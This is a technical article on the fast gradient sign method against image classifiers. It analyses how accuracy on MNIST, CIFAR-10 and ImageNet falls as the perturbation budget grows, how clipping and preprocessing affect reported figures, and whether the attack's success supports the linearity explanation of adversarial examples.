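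Accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing, because FGSM uses the correct label to push each image away from it. For some of the networks below, accuracy falls almost to zero.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

Each digit has its own breaking epsilon, the smallest at which the model misclassifies it. If a digit stays misclassified at every larger epsilon, the accuracy at a given epsilon is the share of digits whose breaking epsilon is higher. The drops in accuracy from one epsilon to the next then form a histogram of breaking epsilons. About 3% of the test digits break before 0.05, and 22.5% break between 0.15 and 0.20. The accuracy curve is steep in the middle because most digits break there.

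Interpolating between the rows suggests that the attack causes misclassification of a quarter of the initially correct digits at an epsilon of about 0.14, half at 0.20 and three quarters at 0.26. If the epsilon at which a digit is first misclassified follows a bell curve with a median of 0.198 and a standard deviation of 0.088, the predicted success rates match all six in the table to within two percentage points.

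This reading assumes that misclassified digits don't return to the correct label as epsilon grows. Goodfellow and colleagues checked one case by moving a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting a maxout network's ten logits. The wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of epsilon. Other digits might still return to the correct label, so the change from one epsilon to the next in the table is the number of newly misclassified digits minus the number that recovered.

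Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most informative single number for attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. They also note that sorting the images by each image's distance gives the whole accuracy curve without further attacks.

A linear classifier with two labels has an exact formula for the breaking epsilon. Let $y$ be +1 or −1, and define the margin as $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Leaving the pixel range aside, the sign step lowers the margin by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, as in the logistic example, so the margin reaches zero at

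$$\epsilon_{\text{break}} = \frac{y(w \cdot x + b)}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The denominator is the same for every image, so the accuracy curve of such a classifier is the distribution of its margins on a different scale. Doubling the weights and the bias makes the classifier more confident, but it doubles both the margin and the denominator, so each image is still misclassified at the same epsilon. A weight on a pixel that is black in every image adds to $\|w\|_1$ without adding to any margin, which lowers the epsilon needed to change a prediction.

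With more than two labels, the attacker can aim for any rival $j$. For linear logits $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, the smallest budget at which any max-norm attack can succeed is

$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_1}.$$

FGSM may need a larger epsilon than this, because it doesn't target a single rival class. In a deep network, the input gradient of $z_y - z_j$ replaces $w_y - w_j$, and the formula gives only an estimate because the gradient changes with the image.

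### Different models at the same budget

Early papers usually reported results at a single epsilon instead of a curve. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used 0.25, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 0.3. All the models below had standard training.

| Model | Source | Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 99.9% |
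| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 99% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 97.5% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 91.1% |
| Maxout network | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| RBF network | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 55.4% |
| Convolutional network | Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 93.6% |

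The two linear models fail almost completely. The logistic regression had a clean error rate of 1.6%, but by the formula above, only about 1% of the digits had a margin larger than $0.25\,\|w\|_1$.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether the Boltzmann machine or the combined networks would resist the attack. The Boltzmann machine is a generative model, so it learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits, but being generative didn't protect it from the attack. Combining twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, didn't help much either. Even when the attack used the gradient of only one of the twelve, the combination misclassified 87.9% of the digits.

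The RBF (radial basis function) network gives a label a high probability only if the image lies close to a stored template for that label. It still misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network's average confidence in its errors was 97.6%. A softmax classifier with ten labels cannot have confidence as low as 1.2%, because its most probable label always has a probability of at least 10%. Low confidence would let a system flag most of the RBF network's mistakes. However, RBF units generalise poorly to new images, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training deeper versions.

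The 2014 formula has no clipping step, so these error rates may be somewhat higher than current code would give for the same models.

Mądry and colleagues tested a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% under FGSM. In separate experiments, they started with a network of 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubled its size. Larger networks withstood single-step attacks better even with standard training, and the benefit was greater at smaller epsilons.

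### Two sweeps from 2026

Newer networks of the same kind fail at similar values of epsilon. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact convolutional network for two epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Like the tutorial's network, it has two convolutional layers, a max pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 128 units.

| Epsilon | Hummel and colleagues | Inkawhich |
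|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 99.12% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | – |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 96.05% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 71.08% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 48.59% |
| 0.25 | – | 27.18% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 14.11% |

The clean accuracies differ by half a percentage point, but at an epsilon of 0.20 the gap is almost 21 points. Random variation in the test images can't explain this, since the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images is only half a point. The tutorial's network has dropout layers and was trained separately, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

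The median breaking epsilons are much closer together, at about 0.17 and 0.20. In the steep part of the curve, a small shift in the epsilon at which digits break changes the accuracy a lot, so comparing two models at a single mid-range epsilon exaggerates their difference. At an epsilon of 0.05, the difference would be almost invisible.

At an epsilon of 0.3, the three convolutional networks have accuracies of 14.1%, 6.4% and 1.7%. The DEEPSEC model did better than all three, with Carlini reporting a 66% success rate for the attack. No single accuracy is therefore typical of MNIST at 0.3, and a model's result is hard to interpret without a baseline trained the same way.

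Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, studied a much weaker classifier, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, trained for 50 epochs on only 1,000 images. They trained three copies from different random seeds and tested them on the first 1,000 test digits. Clean accuracy averaged 89.3%.

| Epsilon | Epsilon on the 0–1 scale | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, scaled gradient | Average change as a share of epsilon, FGSM |
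|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.008 | 85.5% | 88.2% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 0.016 | 80.6% | 86.8% | 59% |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 66.1% | 83.8% | 58% |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 29.6% | 76.6% | 57% |
| 32/255 | 0.125 | 3.8% | 51.4% | 57% |

This network's median breaking epsilon is about 0.05, a quarter of the tutorial network's. At an epsilon of 0.125, it gets almost no digits right, while the tutorial's network would still get roughly four in five. The small training set and the lack of convolutional layers are both possible reasons, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The test digits are unlikely to be the reason, because they come from the cleaner half of the test set.

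Each epsilon in the table is double the one before, which makes the drop in accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255 look more sudden than it is. For each 1/255 added to epsilon, accuracy falls by 1.9, 2.5, 3.6, 4.6 and 1.6 points over the successive intervals, the same slow, fast, slow pattern as in the tutorial. The three copies also differed most where accuracy fell fastest, with a standard deviation of 3 points at 16/255 and only 0.2 points at 2/255 and 32/255.

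The scaled-gradient column is a direct test of the derivation of the sign step. This attack adds $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_\infty$, which has the same max-norm limit as FGSM, but only the pixel with the largest gradient entry moves by the full epsilon, and the others move in proportion to their own entries. At 8/255 it lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM. FGSM needs an epsilon of only about 3/255 to cause the same 5.5-point drop. The many pixels with small gradients have a large combined effect, and scaling the step by the gradient moves them much less than epsilon allows.

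### Clipping on a black background

The last column of that table shows how much of the FGSM step remains after clipping. If all 784 pixels changed by 4/255, the absolute changes would sum to 12.3. Ismalej and colleagues measured an average of 7.22, or 59% of that maximum, equivalent to about 460 pixels changing by the full 4/255.

This implies that about 59% of the pixels, or 460, changed by the full 4/255 and the rest did not change. The measured Euclidean length of the change supports this, since it averages 0.335 and such a change would have a length of 0.336. If many pixels had changed by less than 4/255, the length would have been shorter.

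The cause is the pixel range, which blocks any step that would darken a black pixel or brighten a white one. In a purely black-and-white image, a gradient with equal numbers of positive and negative signs would leave half the pixels unchanged. Grey pixels along the edges of the strokes can move either way, which raises the share above half. As epsilon grows, some of these pixels reach black or white, and the share falls slightly.

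FGSM adds grey specks to part of the image's black background and darkens part of the white strokes. At an epsilon of 0.3, the digit's contrast looks unevenly reduced.

Clipping also raises the epsilon needed to misclassify an image. For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias gives an image with pixels (0.6, 0.3, 0) and correct label +1 a margin of 0.9. The formula gives a breaking epsilon of $0.9/3.5 = 0.257$. But the attack would need to darken the third pixel, which is already black, so clipping blocks that change. Only the first two pixels can reduce the margin, and the true breaking epsilon is $0.9/3 = 0.3$. An exact formula for the clipped attack must leave out the weights of blocked pixels, and those pixels differ from image to image.

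### Why 0.3 is acceptable and 0.5 is not

An epsilon of 0.3 is almost a third of the pixel range, yet people can usually still read the digits. Inkawhich describes the perturbations as starting to become evident at 0.15 and quite evident at 0.3, though the correct digit is still recognisable in every example shown. Carlini and colleagues say, a little more cautiously, that people can often identify the digit at 0.3.

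This is because MNIST pixels are nearly binary. After a change of at most 0.3, a black pixel is no brighter than 0.3 and a white pixel is no darker than 0.7. Setting every pixel below 0.5 to black and every pixel above it to white therefore recovers a purely black-and-white digit exactly. This works for any epsilon below 0.5, because the gap between the darkest possible white and the brightest possible black is $1 - 2\epsilon$. The image still contains the information needed to read the digit, so it is reasonable to expect a classifier to use it.

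MNIST digits have gray pixels at the edges of their strokes. With epsilon at 0.3, an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across a threshold of 0.5, so these edges remain open to attack. Mądry and colleagues found such thresholds in the first layer of adversarially trained networks, but when they built these features in by hand without adversarial training, PGD made the networks misclassify every test digit.

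At an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into the same grey square, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of these squares the same label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits. If a paper reports higher accuracy at this epsilon or above, its attack was too weak. Mądry and colleagues give the example of an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

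FGSM doesn't produce the grey square because it always takes the full step. A pixel with the value 0.4 needs to move by only 0.1 to reach the middle, but with an epsilon of 0.5 FGSM moves it to 0.9 or 0. At an epsilon of 1, every pixel with a nonzero gradient ends up fully black or fully white depending on the gradient's sign, so the original digit affects those pixels only through the gradient.

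## How does misclassification grow with epsilon on CIFAR-10?

FGSM needs a much smaller epsilon on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The usual epsilon is 8/255, or about 0.031, but a network with standard training can lose half of its correct predictions at little more than 1/255.

### Why the usual budget is 8/255

Mądry and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and most later work has kept both values. The CIFAR-10 epsilon is about a tenth of the MNIST one, mainly because small differences between pixels matter more in photographs.

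MNIST digits are nearly binary, so they stay readable after a change of 0.3, but in a CIFAR-10 image a grey cat may differ from the grey pavement behind it by only 0.1. An attacker can erase any difference up to twice epsilon by brightening the darker side and darkening the brighter one. This limit is 0.063 for an epsilon of 8/255 and 0.6 for an epsilon of 0.3.

CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in each colour channel. If two randomly chosen values were independent and normally distributed, an attacker could make them equal about 91% of the time with an epsilon of 0.3, and about 14% of the time with 8/255. An epsilon of 0.3 would therefore let an attacker remove much of what a person needs to recognise the object, and a network's errors on such images would mean little.

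Networks also fail at a smaller $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. By the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, the larger number of inputs should roughly double the effect of a sign step. The classes are harder to tell apart (cats and dogs, for example, share colours, shapes and backgrounds), so the network's margins are probably smaller. Clipping matters less because most pixels in a photograph can move by 8/255 in either direction.

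### One architecture on both datasets

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, Manchingal (2025) attacked standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers at the same values of epsilon. Both classifiers use a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the ResNet-18 in the script. The thesis's multi-step attack has a step size of 1/255, which suggests that epsilon is on the pixel scale from 0 to 1. The second and fourth columns below are calculated.

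| Epsilon | Steps of 1/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success rate | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.08% | – | 99.12% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 41.54% | 54.9% | 98.25% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 20.88% | 77.3% | 94.82% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 9.18% | 90.0% | 72.62% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 5.81% | 93.7% | 49.75% |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 4.43% | 95.2% | 38.08% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 4.05% | 95.6% | 32.43% |

The MNIST column has an S-shape, but the CIFAR-10 column drops by 50 points in the first interval and then flattens out. CIFAR-10 may also start slowly at epsilon values below 0.005, where this grid has no points.

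By interpolation, the median breaking epsilon is about 0.0045 (1.2/255) for CIFAR-10 and about 0.030 for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network therefore fails at roughly a seventh of the MNIST epsilon. CIFAR-10's larger number of inputs would explain only a factor of about two.

That ratio depends on the network as well as the datasets. The small network in Inkawhich's tutorial has a median breaking epsilon of about 0.20 on MNIST, nearly seven times that of the ResNet-50 on the same digits. Changing the network can matter as much as changing the dataset. Comparing the tutorial's MNIST network with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 gives a ratio of more than 40, but part of that comes from the difference between the networks.

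At 8/255, the attack succeeds on about 94% of the initially correct images, which leaves little to measure on a network like this one. That budget is more useful for comparing networks with adversarial training. For networks with standard training, most of the change happens between 0 and 2/255, so 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 are worth adding to the script's list of epsilons.

### Similar clean accuracy, different results

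The published result closest to the script's CIFAR-10 setup comes from *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021). Its network has 18 layers and 11.2 million weights, about as many as the script's ResNet-18. It trained for 100 epochs with random crops and flips, while the script trains for 15 epochs without them. The attack used an epsilon of 3/255 and rounded the results to 8-bit values. After the attack, the network still got 17.2% of the 9,276 images it had originally classified correctly right, or 16.0% of the whole test set.

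Mądry and colleagues tested a narrow ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. Their epsilon is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and their networks standardise each image separately. The table compares these results with the nearest one from Manchingal. All the networks had standard training.

| Network | Source | Clean accuracy | Epsilon | Accuracy under FGSM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
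| 18-layer ResNet type | *Visualizing Representations* | 92.76% | 3/255 (0.012) | 16.0% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Manchingal | 92.08% | 0.030 | 5.8% | 93.7% |
| Narrow ResNet | Mądry and colleagues | 92.7% | 8/255 (0.031) | 27.5% | 70.3% |
| Wide ResNet | Mądry and colleagues | 95.2% | 8/255 (0.031) | 32.7% | 65.7% |

The first two rows are consistent with each other. Interpolating the ResNet-50's results gives an accuracy of about 19% at 3/255, close to the 18-layer network's 16%. The narrow ResNet differs from both. Its clean accuracy is almost the same, but it still gets 27.5% of the images right at more than twice the epsilon that reduces the 18-layer network's accuracy to 16%.

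PGD with the same budget reduces the narrow ResNet's accuracy to less than 1%, so adversarial examples exist for nearly every image and FGSM fails to find many of them. The network's accuracy under FGSM is therefore not evidence that it is more robust.

Two further experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to increasing the loss over a distance of 8/255. In the first, they moved each image by a small random amount before applying FGSM. This lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6% for the narrow network and from 32.7% to 25.1% for the wide one. A random move has no useful direction, so the attack probably improved because it computed the gradient at a point other than the clean image.

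In the second, they computed FGSM examples on one network and tested them on another, independently trained network. Examples from one wide ResNet reduced the accuracy of another to 21.3%, while examples computed with a wide network's own gradient reduced it to 32.7%. If the loss were linear, no other step could raise it more than the one from the network's own gradient. This result comes from a single pair of wide networks. The narrow pair showed the usual pattern, with 32.9% accuracy on examples from the other network and 27.5% on the network's own.

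### Can the 2014 figure be converted?

In the oldest CIFAR-10 result for FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues report that a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the test images at an epsilon of 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. This result is hard to place in the table because the epsilon applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The earlier estimate of 13/255 assumed that the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels.

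However, the usual preprocessing for maxout networks on CIFAR-10 also includes contrast normalisation and whitening. Contrast normalisation divides each image by its own contrast, so the conversion factor differs from image to image. Whitening replaces each value with a combination of many pixels, weighted so that the new values are uncorrelated.

An example with two pixels shows why this prevents a simple conversion. Suppose each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours in a photograph. Whitening turns them into two uncorrelated values, which the code then scales to a standard deviation of 0.5. Raising both new values by 0.1 brightens both pixels by 0.069, or about 18/255. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes each pixel by only 0.016, or about 4/255.

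The pixel change depends on the combination of signs, so an epsilon of 0.1 on whitened data has no single equivalent on the pixel scale. The whitening matrix could be used to convert each perturbed image back to pixels and measure its largest change, but this would differ between images. The 87.15% result shows that the attack works on colour photographs, but it isn't a point on the curve of accuracy against epsilon.

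### When a larger epsilon does less damage

FGSM's success rate can fall as epsilon grows, because a larger step in the same fixed direction can carry an image back into the region of the correct label. This can happen when the loss stops rising along that direction and starts to fall.

Let $s = \text{sign}(g(x))$ be that direction. Clipping aside, the slope of the loss after a step of size epsilon is

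$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon} J(x + \epsilon s) = g(x + \epsilon s) \cdot s = (2q - 1)\,\|g(x + \epsilon s)\|_1,$$

where $q$ is the share of the new gradient's total magnitude at pixels whose sign still matches $s$. At the clean image all the signs match, so $q$ is 1 and the loss rises as fast as possible. Further along, ReLU units switch on and off and the gradient changes. If $q$ drops to one half, the loss stops rising, and below that it falls. The attack keeps moving in the same direction regardless.

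Suppose the correct logit for an image exceeds the largest other logit by a margin of 1.5. Along the FGSM path, the margin falls by 0.5 for each 1/255 until epsilon reaches 4/255, and then rises by 0.25 for each 1/255. The network starts to misclassify the image at 3/255. The attack succeeds at 4/255, where the margin is −0.5, but the margin returns to zero at 6/255 and reaches 0.5 at 8/255, where the attack fails.

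In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an Inception v3 network with standard training on 50,000 ImageNet images. One attack was a single targeted sign step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They also ran this attack on a deeper version of the network, and ordinary FGSM on a copy of Inception v3 from earlier in training.

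| Epsilon | Least-likely step, Inception v3 | Least-likely step, deeper network | FGSM, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 33.5% | 40.7% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 30.0% | 37.9% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Under the least-likely step, Inception v3's accuracy stops falling at 4/255 and rises by 2.3 points between 8/255 and 16/255. With 50,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is only about 0.2 points. The rise means that at least 1,150 images were misclassified at 8/255 but classified correctly at 16/255. The deeper network's accuracy follows the same pattern.

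In this experiment, the error rate under FGSM levels off but does not fall. An eightfold increase in epsilon, from 2/255 to 16/255, lowers the network's accuracy by just four more points. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which tested other large image-recognition networks, did find a slight fall in error rate at larger epsilons. VGG19's error rate fell from 98.10% at an epsilon of 4% to 97.36% at 10%, and ResNeXt-50's fell from 91.16% at 8% to 90.74% at 10%.

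On CIFAR-10, there is weaker evidence that accuracy rises again at larger epsilon. The accuracy of Manchingal's ResNet-50 keeps falling up to an epsilon of 0.05, although it drops by only 1.4 and 0.4 points over the last two intervals. A Bayesian network in the same thesis, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, reaches its lowest accuracy of 5.96% at an epsilon of 0.03, then rises to 6.26% and 6.47%. The total gain is about 50 images in 10,000, which is too small to be strong evidence.

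Mądry and colleagues offer some support for this. They plotted the loss for five CIFAR-10 images along the paths from each clean image to its FGSM and PGD examples. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the clean image, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the allowed region.

A curve can also be flat because the gradient is zero for many images. Manchingal proposes a random-set network, which assigns scores to sets of labels as well as to single labels. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM is 63.42% at an epsilon of 0.005 and still 60.35% at 0.05. Manchingal attributes this to the network's very confident predictions, for which the loss and its gradient are zero. The flat part of this curve therefore probably counts many images that the attack never changed, and it provides little evidence about whether other changes of the same size would fool the network.

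To keep a turn in the curve from making a model look more robust, an evaluation can count an image as surviving a budget only if it survives every smaller epsilon on the grid as well. The optional `breaking_epsilon` function already records the smallest successful value for each image:

```python
grid = [k / 255 for k in (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16)]
smallest = torch.cat([
    breaking_epsilon(model, x.to(device), y.to(device), grid)
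    for x, y in test_loader])
for epsilon in grid:
    share = (smallest > epsilon).float().mean().item()
    print(f"epsilon {epsilon:.4f}  accuracy {share:.4f}")
```

Under this rule, accuracy can't rise with epsilon. For the least-likely step on Inception v3, it would be at most 27.2% at 16/255 instead of 29.5%. The usual full-step accuracy is still worth reporting alongside it because most published FGSM results use that definition.

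### How to read a reported figure

Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports that FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 reduced a convolutional network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.19% to 49.32%. At face value, this network is far more robust than any in the tables above. Before making that comparison, a reader needs to know several things:

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
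| The scale of epsilon | On the pixel scale, 0.1 is 25.5/255. On images standardised with a standard deviation of 0.25, it is only about 6/255. |
| Whether the attack clips to the valid range | Skipping the clip gives the attacker extra freedom. |
| The architecture and training | Networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ by more than 20 points under the same attack. |
| Whether dropout was off | Active dropout makes the gradient less reliable. |
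| Which images count | If the attack corrected no mistakes, 49.32% of all images means a success rate of 37%. |
| The accuracy at other epsilons | A single value can't show whether the curve has flattened or turned. |

Chowdhury standardises the colour images before training, uses a network with dropout, gives the layer sizes only as symbols, and writes the attack without a clipping step. Standardisation makes the smaller interpretation of epsilon, about 6/255, plausible. It doesn't fully explain the high accuracy, because Manchingal's ResNet-50 classifies only about 7% of the images correctly at a similar epsilon.

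Two inconsistencies in the paper are further reasons for caution. One figure's caption gives an epsilon of 0.01 instead of 0.1. On standardised images, 0.01 would be about 0.0025 on the pixel scale, and interpolating the ResNet-50's results at that value gives a success rate of 27%. This is closer to 37% than the 90% or more expected at 6/255 is, but it doesn't prove that the attack used 0.01, because the networks differ. In the CIFAR-10 example, the text describes a truck that the network mistakes for an airplane after the attack, but the label above the attacked image gives airplane as both the original class and the prediction.

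The clean accuracies are unusual too. The corresponding MNIST network classifies 86.22% of the unmodified digits correctly, while the small network in Inkawhich's tutorial gets 99%. A network that hasn't learned its task well is a poor guide to how networks with standard training respond to the attack.

Uncertain units can also affect other comparisons. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (2024) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet trained on CIFAR images falls from 73.8% to 32.0% at an epsilon of 0.05, and to 16.7%, 11.1% and 9.14% at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Manchingal's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of only 4.05% at 0.05. If the first network's epsilon applied to normalised inputs with a standard deviation of 0.25, its 0.05 would be about 3/255 on the original pixel scale, and the gap to the other networks would be much smaller.

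Some papers give enough information to work out the scale of epsilon. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and *Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2024) both describe an epsilon of 0.02 as a change of approximately 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, although $0.02 \times 255$ is about 5. The description makes sense if the code added 0.02 to normalised images, because the usual standard deviation for ImageNet preprocessing is about 0.225 and $0.02 \times 0.225 \times 255$ is 1.15. In that case, the largest epsilon in both works, 0.10, is just under 6/255 on the pixel scale, and the error rates of VGG19 and ResNeXt-50 had begun to fall by that value.

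## Does the method work because neural networks are nearly linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM as evidence for their theory that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity.

"Nearly linear" can mean three things. The strictest claim is that the logits are exactly linear in the pixels everywhere within the epsilon limit. A weaker claim, and the only one FGSM needs, is that the linearised loss, or tangent, still gives a useful direction for a step of size epsilon. The most ambitious claim is that linearity causes adversarial examples. The evidence contradicts the first claim, supports the second up to an epsilon that depends on the network, and leaves the third in doubt.

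### The case for linearity

Many networks use ReLU or maxout units because their nearly linear behaviour makes them easy to train. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, but researchers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack derived from a linear model should also fool these networks, and they took the success of a single gradient step as support for this explanation.

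Their plot of a maxout network's logits for the handwritten 4 is more direct evidence, because the curves are conspicuously piecewise linear. But a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits form straight segments along any line through input space. The plot is still informative because the segments are long enough to see and the wrong labels persist over wide ranges of epsilon, though it covers only one digit and one network.

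This result conflicts with an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, very rare yet arbitrarily close to every point. An attacker would then have to find an exact point. If the loss is nearly linear, however, any change with a large enough positive dot product with the gradient will cause an error, so errors fill broad regions and even a crude step can reach them.

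A linear score also keeps growing with distance from the training data, so a nearly linear classifier should be confident about meaningless images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network, 59.8% for softmax regression and 0% for an RBF network, whose confidence falls with distance from its stored templates. These results fit the theory, but noise images are much further from real digits than any FGSM example.

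### Why different models make the same mistakes

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, and the two models often assign the same wrong label. Overfitting does not easily explain this agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they generated adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and classified them with softmax regression and an RBF network.

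| Models compared | Same wrong label, when both erred | Same wrong label, all maxout errors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression and maxout | 84.6% | 54.6% |
| RBF network and maxout | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| RBF network and softmax regression | 53.6% | – |

The two columns imply that about 65% of the images that fooled the maxout network also fooled softmax regression, compared with about 29% for the RBF network.

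A model choosing among the nine wrong labels at random would match another model's error 11% of the time. The fair baseline is probably higher, because a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. The RBF network matched the maxout network in more than half of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is itself partly linear, but similarity between digits could also explain the match. The 30-point gap between softmax regression and the RBF network is therefore better evidence for the theory than softmax regression's 84.6% match rate alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is consistent with a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

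Models can share errors without being linear, because two curved functions can have gradients that point in similar directions at the same image. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the input gradients of pairs of models on MNIST and found that pairs with higher cosine similarity between their gradients had more similar adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that the correlation between two networks' gradients became less significant as the networks grew.

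### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every region that a straight line between two images passes through. Along such a line, the input to each ReLU unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, and the algorithm can solve for the crossing point. Between crossings, the layer's output also changes at a constant rate, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for the next layer on each segment.

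Sotoudeh and Thakur used this method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to compare the line from a test image to its FGSM example with a line of the same length in a random direction. The FGSM line crossed many regions. In one set of results for standard training, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many as the random line, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.76 for the middle half of the images. They conclude that this falsifies the core assumption of the linear explanation.

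Having many linear pieces rules out exact linearity, but the number of pieces shows little about how much the slope changes between them. A function with 100 equal pieces, whose slopes alternate between 0.9 and 1.1, ends at the same height as a straight line with a slope of 1 that starts from the same point. But a function with only two equal pieces, with slopes of 1 and −1, ends at the height where it started.

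Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the theory needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each region along the path. The average error was more than 250%. This makes the tangent a poor predictor of how much the output will change, but the gradient at the clean image could still give a good direction for the step. For example, if the gradient grows to 3.5 times its original length without changing direction, the error is 250%, but the sign step is still the best one.

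The loss can produce such errors even when the score is exactly linear. In the logistic example from the derivation, the loss gradient grows by 130% along the FGSM path, although FGSM is exact there. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their reference gradient as the one FGSM uses. If they mean the gradient of the loss, the softmax may account for part of the 250%. They don't state the epsilon for this average, so we can't tell from it at what epsilon the linear approximation becomes unreliable.

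### Why one step can be enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, derive a bound that shows how constant the gradient has to be. Let $f$ be a classifier's score, and suppose the tangent predicts that a step along the gradient will raise it by $\eta$. Let $r$ be the largest change in the gradient within the length of the step, divided by the gradient's length at the start:

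$$r = \max_{\delta} \frac{\|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

The actual rise is then between $(1 - r)\eta$ and $(1 + r)\eta$. If $r$ is one third, the score rises by at least two thirds of the predicted amount. If $r$ is 2.5, the bound doesn't guarantee that the score will rise.

They prove that $r$ is small for most two-layer networks with random weights, if the networks are wide enough but not exponentially wide. For an image with $d$ values of typical size 1, the score and the length of its gradient are both around 1, so a step of Euclidean length around 1 is enough to change the sign of the score. The image itself has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

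In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever the step enters a new linear region, but Bubeck and colleagues prove that its total change is small over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. The network's output can therefore be almost linear along a path that crosses many regions.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the result to random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers. The simplified version of their proof follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. With high probability, the score is at most $a$ in absolute value, the gradient's length is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the score by at least

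$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is enough to reverse its sign. The full proof does the same for a single step. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work there.

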